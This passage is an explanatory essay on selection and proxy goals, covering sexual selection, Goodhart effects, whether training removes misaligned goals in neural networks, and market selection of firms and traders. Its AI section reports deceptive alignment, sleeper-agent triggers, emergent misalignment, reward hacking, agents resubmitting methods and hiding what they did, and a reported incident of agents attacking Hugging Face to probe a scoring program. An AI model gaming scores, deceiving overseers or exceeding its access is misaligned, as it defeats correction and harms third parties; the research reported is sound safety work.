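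The biologist Russell Lande turned the idea into equations in 1981, and a simplified version shows when the process runs away. Let T be how far the average tail exceeds the best length for survival, and let P be the average strength of the preference. The selection pressure on tails is

S = aP − cT

where a is the advantage in mating and c is the cost in survival. In each generation, T rises by GS/2 and P by BS/2. Here G is the inherited variation in tail length, and B measures how strongly the genes for long tails and for the preference occur together. The halves are there because only males have the tails. The pressure itself then changes by

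ΔS = ½(aB − cG)S

If cG is greater than aB, the pressure dies away and tails settle at some length, usually longer than is best for survival. If aB is greater, the pressure grows and tails lengthen ever faster. With a at 0.1, G at 1 and B at 0.3, a survival cost c of 0.05 makes the pressure shrink by 1% per generation, while a cost of 0.02 makes it grow by 0.5%. Something outside the equations must eventually stop this growth, such as a lack of further variation or too few surviving males.

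Males with long tails leave more young in this population, so a long tail is aligned with the selected measure. Long tails were originally worth preferring because they indicated health, but they are no longer a reliable sign of it. A female that chose a sturdy short-tailed male might have healthier sons, but few females would mate with them. Biologists still disagree about how much ornamentation in nature this explains, because many ornaments do seem to indicate good condition.

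### What helps, and what it costs

Improving the measure is the most direct remedy. In the example with 1,000 candidates, halving the standard deviation of the error raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. Getting the same result with the original score would take about 30 times as many candidates. But better measures take a lot of data. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. A developer whose customers look at benchmark scores might also not welcome a better measure, because the models' average score fell by 0.10 when Eicher made scores track true value more closely.

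Sometimes it is enough to use the existing scores better. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because one can allow for the noise. For example, if true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a candidate who scores 4 on a test with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1. A candidate who scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, and is therefore the better choice despite the lower score. This method requires knowing how noisy each test is, and it does not help against ways of gaming a test that nobody has anticipated.

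Capping the score gives some protection against such tricks, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. In the earlier example of a million candidates, about ten have a trick worth 20 points. If every score above 5 is treated as equal, about 200 honest candidates tie with those ten. Picking one of them at random gives an average true value of about 2.6, compared with 1.1 without the cap. But the cap also makes it impossible to tell the very good candidates from the merely good. If nobody had a trick, it would lower the winner's true value from 3.4 to 2.7.

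People can also change the measure as selection proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the chatbot covered the same distance in k rounds instead of one, with the reward model retrained on fresh human judgements each round, its final gold score would rise by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which cannot hold indefinitely, because the formula would then allow an unlimited gain as the rounds got smaller. Fresh data reduces the losses from extremal Goodhart but not the ordinary noise that causes regressional Goodhart. New test questions can also backfire, as they did in Eicher's simulation when nothing else changed.

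Stopping early requires no extra computation, but it gives up some of the benefit. The curves Gao and colleagues found can be used to estimate how much. Whatever the values of α and β, best-of-n sampling that goes half the distance to the peak, measured by d, gets 75% of the greatest possible gain. Going twice the distance to the peak loses the entire gain. For reinforcement learning, the figures are about 85% at half the distance and 61% at twice. In the earlier example, where the peak came at about 1,400 answers, half the distance means choosing the best of only 12.

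If the curves hold, stopping too soon is therefore safer than stopping too late. But the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model. A developer has to estimate it from occasional human ratings or from a separate test not used in the selection.

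## Whether further training removes a misaligned goal from a neural network

Developers who find that a model misbehaves usually train it further. The extra training may remove the goal behind the misbehaviour, or it may change only what the model does in situations like those used in training.

### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Gradient descent works on a number called the loss, which is lower when the network does better. At each step, it changes every parameter θ_i by

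Δθ_i = −η ∂L/∂θ_i

Here L is the loss, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂θ_i is the rate at which the loss changes if θ_i changes and every other parameter stays the same.

A network in training does not compete with other networks, and gradient descent adjusts each of its parameters separately. A harmful parameter therefore cannot spread just because it occurs alongside useful ones, as a harmful appetite can in a population of animals. Gradient descent also doesn't depend on a better variant appearing, because it calculates which small changes would improve the existing network.

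These advantages don't guarantee that a bad sub-goal will disappear. One parameter usually affects many behaviours, and the derivative sums their effects on the loss. Suppose a slight increase in one parameter lowers the loss by 3 units on common tasks but also strengthens a bad habit, which raises the loss by 1 unit. Gradient descent will increase the parameter, and the habit will get stronger unless changes to other parameters counteract it.

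### What reward can reach

A game or a test returns a reward but no derivative, so reinforcement learning estimates one from the network's own attempts. If π_θ(a) is the probability that the network takes action a, R(a) is the reward for that action and J is the average reward, then

∂J/∂θ_i = E[R(a) × ∂ log π_θ(a)/∂θ_i]

This is called the policy gradient. The network takes an action, and training makes that action more likely if the reward was better than usual and less likely if it was worse.

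The formula contains actions and rewards, but not the goal that led to an action. While the button works, the network whose goal is to light a lamp takes the same actions as the one whose goal is to press a button. Both therefore get the same rewards, and training puts no pressure on either goal.

An action also has to happen before training can penalise it. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-million chance of sabotaging any given task. There is about a 90% chance that it never does so in 100,000 training attempts. If people then use the network for a billion tasks, it will sabotage about 1,000 of them.

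Even with perfect knowledge of the average reward, training removes rare actions slowly. Let p be the probability of a bad action that loses c units of reward, and suppose that p depends on a single parameter z through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each step then changes p by about

Δp ≈ −ηc[p(1 − p)]²

Selection in a population changes a trait's share by about −s p(1 − p), without the square in the gradient descent formula. In the earlier example of a trait that costs 1%, selection took about as long to reduce the trait's share from 50% to 1% as from 1% to 0.01%. With gradient descent, the second reduction takes about 92 times as long as the first. Real networks share parameters between situations, so training on other tasks can change the probability of a rare action much faster than this, but it can raise the probability as well as lower it.

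### From a proxy to the right goal

evhub and colleagues call a network pseudo-aligned if it does well in training while optimising for something other than the score. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible cleans well in training but, given the chance, will scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. Another robot, whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, works well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

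A network can also behave well because of a false belief. A robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room if it believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. Once it learns the truth, it stops cleaning. If this happens during training, its score falls and gradient descent can correct it, but not if training has already ended.

There is a reasonable argument that training should turn these proxies into the right goal. Because gradient descent is local, it tends to build the parts of a network that are useful on their own before those that depend on many other parts. The sweeping robot has to learn how its actions lead to sweeping, and a robot whose goal is clean floors also has to learn how sweeping leads to clean floors. evhub and colleagues therefore expect a network to become competent at pursuing proxies first and then, possibly, to become robustly aligned, meaning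 that its goal matches the score in new situations too.

The extra parts may not improve the score, because they help only in situations where doing well on the proxy doesn't mean scoring well. If the robot never has a chance to scatter dust in training, having clean floors as its goal doesn't raise its score. Developers can try to create such situations deliberately, which AI researchers call adversarial training. For this to work, every wrong goal that is easier for training to reach than the right one must lead to a lower score in at least one training situation.

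evhub and colleagues think this will be very hard for complicated goals. They measure how easy a goal is to reach by how few bits it takes to describe. If the right goal takes 10 bits, there are about 1,000 shorter descriptions. If it takes 30, there are more than a billion, and ruling out every one separately would be hopeless. But a single situation can rule out many wrong goals at once. If each new situation eliminated half of those that remained, 30 well-chosen situations would be enough for a billion. How hard the problem is therefore depends on how well developers can choose situations, and they can't easily choose one that would expose a goal they haven't thought of.

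### Deceptive alignment

Even if adversarial training eventually works, the network has the wrong goal for part of training. Evhub and colleagues warn that it might become deceptively aligned during this period, working out which actions score well and taking them while keeping its own goal.

Adversarial training is less useful against a deceptive network. If a deceptive version of the sweeping robot were given a chance to scatter dust, it would recognise that scattering lowers its score and leave the floor clean. If it behaves correctly in every training situation, it receives the same rewards as a robot with the right goal, so the policy gradient does not favour one over the other.

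The hopeful argument therefore works only if training fixes the goal before the network understands training well enough to deceive. A deceptive network will make mistakes at first, and training will penalise them. But the network can avoid further penalties either by acquiring a better goal or by deceiving more carefully, and training rewards both equally.

evhub and colleagues suggest selecting networks partly by their internal workings instead of relying only on behaviour. They also point out a difficulty, which is that the selection method may have to be better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them. At the time, in 2019, they considered the available tools for inspecting networks inadequate.

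### Reward as reinforcement

These arguments treat the score as a target that the network's goal may or may not reach. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects this picture of reinforcement learning. It argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which usually concern the task. When a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins. The reward makes the robot better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up, but doesn't automatically make it want the button pressed.

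Turner expects a clever robot of this kind to leave the button alone even after it finds out what the button does. Pressing it would lead training to strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would end up putting away less rubbish. People often avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour, but they typically require it to keep trying every action, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

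He also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce something that wants reward, citing human evolution as a counterexample. If the goal is the only red object in a game, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

If Turner is right, further training will strengthen or weaken the habits that are active during that training, rather than gradually pull the network's goal towards reward. A habit that is inactive may survive unchanged. This account fits the policy gradient well. It also implies that developers have some control, since they can choose which habits to exercise.

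Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods and says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a language model. This omission is important because most advanced AI systems now start this way. A language model's training text already includes material about tests, graders and rewards, so the model may well be reasoning about the grader when it earns a reward, and the reward would then strengthen that reasoning. Turner accepts that a model could come to value reward this way. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward-seeking model, which suggests that this can happen in practice, at least when many training tasks are open to reward hacking.

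### Coins, cheese and keys

Early experiments used small video games, in which researchers could control exactly what an agent encountered during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

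Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from ordinary failure, in which an agent gets stuck or dies.

The agent missed far fewer coins in the test when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomisation helped further. Missing every coin in those levels would lose an agent an average of only 0.2 points per level, but this was evidently enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and found that the agent could then collect coins anywhere in a level.

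In other games, correcting the goal took more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. It still went to the corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, so going straight to the corner no longer always worked. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with randomly placed cheese, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

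In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward cannot have determined this choice, which came from some built-in tendency of the network or the training method.

An agent can pursue a proxy more than the goal requires, even when the proxy is only a means to that goal. In one game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned rewards only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it could not use all the keys.

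Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted future rewards had learned to value a particular location. Removing a misaligned goal from such a network may therefore require changing more than one proxy.

In these experiments the levels were varied from the start of training, so the results show how to prevent a wrong goal rather than how to remove an established one. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to testing removal. It describes an agent that trained first on levels where the coin was always on the right, then on levels where it was not. The agent received no rewards in the new levels but learned to go for the coin, whereas an ordinary agent kept running past it. The method was designed to identify different goals that fit the same training data.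 More information about situations where two goals differ can therefore help even without new rewards, though this result comes from one agent in one simple game.

### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Researchers can test removal more directly in language models, by putting a bad behaviour in and then trying to train it out. In 2024, Hubinger and others trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bad behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

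The researchers had deliberately planted those triggers. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training could produce something similar by accident. They used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

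The researchers trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on insecure code and on ordinary helpful conversations. In some runs they mixed the two, and in others they trained on the code first. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. They asked each question both normally and with an instruction to answer inside a code template, which resembled the insecure code data.

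| Training | Misaligned answers, asked normally | Misaligned answers, with the code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples hid the misalignment from ordinary tests. Even when nine in ten examples were insecure code, an ordinary test found almost nothing wrong, but a quarter of the answers were misaligned when the test used the template. A smaller experiment with recipes had the same result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish recipes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

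Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better, leaving 0.41% of answers misaligned, compared with 25.0% after mixing. Dubiński and colleagues stress that it did not eliminate the problem, since misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the template as without it, and an untrained model gave none. The later conversations contained no code templates, so the result is fairly good evidence that further training can remove most of a bad tendency, even outside the situations it covers.

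Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bad examples changes its general behaviour and also learns to behave differently when it sees features that distinguish those examples, such as a code template or the mention of fish. Good examples without those features mostly correct the general behaviour. If none of the good examples contain the features, the bad behaviour tied to them does not increase the training loss on those examples.

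A developer who knew about the insecure code could test for its effects with code templates. But bad examples can get into training data without anyone noticing, and then nobody knows which cues to try. Some cues are also hard to predict. In one experiment, the training data gave a model a Hitler persona that appeared when questions used a certain format. Including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training almost stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the instruction was absent, but it did so nearly every time the instruction was present. Some versions did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

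Inoculation prompting uses an instruction that makes bad behaviour seem appropriate during training, so that the model is less likely to behave that way elsewhere. This can be useful, but it appears to confine the behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the technique works better when a model trains on its own answers, or when the training data includes reasoning. In a test where models learned to give false answers to trivia questions, using the model's own answers reduced misalignment when the instruction was present from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1% in a different model.

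### Models that learned to cheat

Developers would not normally train a model on insecure code, but they often train models on tasks with loopholes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic let models learn reward hacking in coding tasks like those the company uses to train its products. These models also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human judgements of conversations.

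According to Dubiński and colleagues, this safety training, which used conversations, eliminated the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations. But up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Inoculation prompting was more successful. When the instructions in training said that reward hacking was acceptable, misalignment fell by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train its Claude models.

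Researchers outside Anthropic could not check these results directly because they did not have its models or training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the results at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They used four openly available models and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one setting, they described the loopholes but told the models not to use them. In another, the models learned about the loopholes beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents.

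Reward hacking was easy to produce. All four models learned it in the first setting under most of the training conditions, and two learned it from the documents. Broader misalignment was much less consistent. The worst model in the documents setting averaged 12.8% over six tests, but most of this came from a single test in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, became hardly any more misaligned in the first setting, and became less misaligned when the researchers accidentally combined the two settings.

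Training on the documents alone, without any reward hacking, made two of the models more misaligned, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. So the link between reward hacking and wider misalignment seems to depend on the model and the documents it was trained on. Golechha and colleagues also found that some models stopped reward hacking during training and later started again. A developer who ended training in between might have believed that the reward hacking was permanently gone.

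An incident in July 2026 showed how far agents may go to get a good score. While OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

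This looks like interest in the score itself, which Turner did not expect to be an agent's main goal, but an agent that wants to complete its task might also turn to the scoring program when it finds that it can't. METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, but to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts they had to rely heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident shows that the agents' training had not removed this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether more training could.

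### Training that worked

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The repaired models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

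Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and shared the results. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so about three quarters of their methods used text written by the model they were repairing.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against methods that only improved a score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and on each of these they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

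closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 4% of the other gives 16%, while closing 30% of both gives 30%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models repaired with their top-scoring methods also beat the original model on ten further benchmarks that the agents had never seen, one for each failure. The researchers then tested the best methods with an automated auditor, which holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure, whether the conversation lasted one, three or five turns. The same methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7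 times as large.

These results are hard to explain as suppression only where the researchers were measuring, because the agents' search used neither the hidden benchmarks nor the auditor. Varied measurement seems to be important, since when the agents tried to improve the score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The CoinRun results were similar, though there the variety came from placing coins randomly rather than from adding benchmarks.

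Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, though, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates its quality.

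Some agents took advantage of this noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. None of the methods Chen and colleagues report as best came from an attempt they had identified as cheating.

In a test on a much more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 5 also spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The winning data set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score in the auditor's tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

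Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten failures. They also rejected methods that made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well only in tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

This approach works only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing for those would be far slower than a half-hour training run. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced the misalignment.

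## Whether markets remove agents that do not maximise profit

Developers have to notice a bad goal before they can train against it, but a market seems to work without anyone noticing, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, whatever its managers wanted. Many economists have therefore argued for the market selection hypothesis, that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, and only investors who behave as if they were rational. If it is right, a market corrects any sub-goal that lowers profit, such as a manager's wish to run a bigger company.

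### The argument from survival

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that nobody can set out to maximise profit when the future is uncertain. Each decision has a range of possible results, and one decision may have a better average result but a greater risk of disaster. Economists can still predict which firms will survive. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, although none of them knew it had petrol.

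The same reasoning applies to firms that never adjust. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour anyway.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he could solve the equations for the path of each ball. The player can't solve them, but he would not be an expert if his shots differed much from the solutions. Similarly, Friedman argued, a firm whose habits happen to match those of a profit-maximiser will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this debate, quotes a similar claim by Stephen Enke that active competition would eventually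 leave only firms at or very near the optimum.

Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, which it gets by being better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Fisher's theorem has the same limitation, since selection can only favour the best of the variants that exist.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are left after a thousand years. If a firm has lasted a century, we therefore can't rule out luck as the reason without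 knowing how many firms started out with it.

### What a successful firm passes on

Selection changes a population only if success carries over to the next round. In Alchian's account, imitation is the counterpart of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that this leaves out how firms keep and copy successful behaviour. If a firm maximises profit without meaning to, its rivals can't easily learn what it did right. For example, a bakery that sets its prices by tossing a coin each month may happen to choose the most profitable ones in March. It will earn more that month, but neither the bakery nor a rival that copies its method will do any better in April. In the Price equation, the copying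 term would cancel the selection term. Winter also pointed out that selection has little effect where competition is weak.

Winter later worked on models that include the missing inheritance, some with Richard Nelson. Blume and Easley describe the basic mechanism, in which firms pay for expansion from retained profits. When prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, profit-maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate.

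Markets can take a long time to remove less profitable firms. Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything. If they start at the same size, the more profitable firm needs about 250 years to become 99 times as large as the other. If the more profitable firm instead pays out half its profit as dividends, it grows by only 5% a year and falls behind the less profitable one.

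Dividends can also lead to bankruptcy. Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because its owners would rather take the rest as dividends. Suppose the reserve covers four bad years and one year in five is bad. The chance that any given five years are all bad is 1 in 3,125, but a run of five will eventually occur and bankrupt the firm. Dutta and Radner found that the rules most likely to keep a firm in business are not those that maximise expected profit.

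Another weak point is the assumption that prices stay fixed. As successful firms expand, they change the prices that made them successful. A firm that uses a lot of oil may be the most profitable while oil is cheap, but its growth will raise the price of oil and help rivals that use less. In 2002, Blume and Easley proved that if such an economy settles down, only profit-maximisers remain. But it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

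Friedman noted that a firm losing resources can survive only if somebody adds more from outside. Investors free to invest anywhere would fund such a firm only if their expectations were mistaken, so the survival of badly run firms depends partly on whether the market removes badly informed investors.

### Traders with mistaken beliefs

The usual argument is that good forecasters get richer and bad ones get poorer, so prices come to reflect the good forecasts. This argument works best in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event.

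Suppose each round ends in heads or tails, and traders can buy claims that pay out on only one outcome. The true chance of heads is 0.5. One trader knows this, and another believes the chance is 0.6. Each divides their savings between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they believe, which is the best plan for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption.

Each head multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth, relative to the accurate trader's, by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one head and one tail, the mistaken trader's relative wealth is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it was, an average loss of about 2% a round.

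If the two traders start with equal wealth and save equally, the mistaken one still has about a 14% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 rounds, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

Patience also affects relative wealth. More patient traders have a higher discount factor, β, and with logarithmic satisfaction they save that share of their wealth. If the mistaken trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate one 0.95, the difference in saving multiplies the mistaken trader's relative wealth by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, each round. This slightly more than makes up for the 2% loss.

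In rounds like these, a single number combines the two effects:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the trader's belief. The sum is zero for accurate beliefs and grows with the size of the error. Only traders with the highest index survive, meaning that everyone else's share of consumption falls to zero in the long run.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | ln β | Loss from error | Survival index |
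|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Mistaken but more patient | 0.97 | 0.6 | −0.0305 | 0.0204 | −0.0509 |

So the mistaken trader survives and the accurate one vanishes, but the margin is very small, and a belief of 0.61 would reverse the result. On a typical path, the mistaken trader needs about 10,900 rounds to go from equal wealth to 99 times as much. Even then, there is about a 40% chance that the accurate trader is ahead by luck.

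Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if some traders have correct expectations and all traders are equally patient, only those with correct expectations survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to any complete market in which the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these markets, so a cautious trader and a bold one with the same patience and beliefs have the same prospects.

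Their explanation doesn't depend on the particular bets. Someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.6 considers it impossible for heads to come up half the time over an endless run of rounds. This trader will therefore sell all consumption in that case for more consumption in cases that seem possible, and in a complete market somebody will buy it. When heads does come up half the time, the trader is left with nothing to consume.

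The less patient trader in the table prefers to consume early, so ending up with almost nothing after consuming more at the start is not a mistake. The market selects for wealth, while the trader's goal is a satisfying lifetime of consumption. Blume and Easley had found a similar gap in 1992, when they compared rules for saving and investing. Selection favoured the rule under which a trader's expected share of wealth grew fastest, and some rational rules lost to rules that no rational trader would choose.

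High average returns don't guarantee survival either. De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns than accurate ones, because they take more risk. But variation lowers long-run growth, as it did for Harris's lineages of programs, so these traders can still fall behind.

### When traders cannot bet on the mistake

Real markets are incomplete, meaning that claims on some possible events aren't available to buy. A trader with accurate beliefs may therefore have no way to profit from someone else's error.

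Blume and Easley give an example in which some traders are too optimistic about what an asset will pay. Their demand raises its price. Accurate traders see that the asset is now a poor investment, so they sensibly consume more today and save less. The optimists save more and eventually own nearly everything.

Suppose the asset is the only investment available, so everyone earns the same return on savings. If optimists save 96% of their wealth each round and accurate traders save 94%, optimists who start with equal wealth will have 99 times as much as the accurate traders after about 220 rounds. In a complete market, the accurate traders could bet against the optimistic forecast and win. Here they can't make that bet, so the optimists lose no money to them, and their mistaken forecast leads them to save more.

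Accurate traders don't always lose in incomplete markets. Sandroni points out that those with logarithmic utility still have an advantage, probably because they save the same share of their wealth whatever return they expect. When Blume and Easley wrote their survey, it was still unclear how far market selection works in incomplete markets in general.

### A distortion that changes what rivals do

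In these models, traders' goals and beliefs affect how others behave only through prices. Where there are only a few competitors, a firm can gain from having a goal other than profit because its rivals respond to that goal. Unlike the sub-goals that help bounded learners, such a goal can help even a firm with perfect information and unlimited ability to calculate.

Take two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms produce x and y, the first earns

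(12 − x − y)x

Its most profitable output is (12 − y)/2. When both firms maximise profit, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose the first firm values each unit it sells at 3 more than the price, perhaps because its managers care about market share. Its preferred output becomes (15 − y)/2. The second firm knows this and still maximises profit. The first firm then produces 6, the second cuts its output to 3, and the price falls to 3. The first firm earns 18 in actual profit and the second earns 9.

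The first firm's goal is not to maximise profit, but the firm earns more than it would by pursuing profit directly. If it did aim to maximise profit and merely announced that it would produce 6, the second firm would not believe it, because a profit-maximiser facing an output of 3 would produce 4.5.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, modelled how selection acts on such biases. Firms or people from a large population meet in random pairs, and types that earn more become more common. The main version of the model treats the bias as overconfidence, because a firm that overestimates by 3 what customers will pay behaves exactly like one that places an extra value of 3 on each sale.

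If the two firms have biases t and u, the first earns

(12 + 2t − u)(12 − t − u)/9

The most profitable bias for the first firm is then (12 − u)/4. This is 3 against an unbiased rival, 2.25 against a rival with a bias of 3, and about 2.44 against a rival with a bias of 2.25. The sequence converges to 2.4, which is the most profitable bias against a rival with the same bias. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population converges to this kind of value from any starting mixture that includes every possible bias. They state the result for products that are not perfect substitutes, but the same calculation works here.

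| First firm's bias | Second firm's bias | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 17.92 |

Once both firms have a bias of 2.4, each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would earn if neither had a bias. But a firm that gave up its bias alone would earn only 10.24. If each firm also had fixed costs of 12, selection would have turned a profit of 4 into a loss of 0.48. Customers benefit, since they now buy 9.6 units at a price of 2.4 instead of 8 units at a price of 4.

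Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004) show in *What to Maximize if You Must* that this result extends beyond duopolies. In almost every game they consider, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player benefits from having some amount of it when the other player has none, so selection on actual payoffs does not lead to a population of payoff-maximisers.

A small bias directly costs the first firm very little because profit hardly changes with output near the most profitable level. If the rival kept producing 4, a bias of 0.3 would lower the first firm's profit by only 0.02. But the rival responds by cutting its output slightly, which adds much more than that, so the first firm's profit rises from 16 to 16.38.

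The distortion that selection favours depends on the game. Heifetz and colleagues also let players care about each other's payoffs. Selection then leads to mild spite when one player's action harms the other, as with competing products, and to mild altruism when it helps the other.

"Almost every game" here means almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, and small changes in goals lead to small changes in behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two fixed options, where a slight bias may change nothing. The theorem also shows only that some amount of a distortion helps, and the amount may be negative. In the duopoly, a firm that undervalued its sales would do worse than a profit-maximiser.

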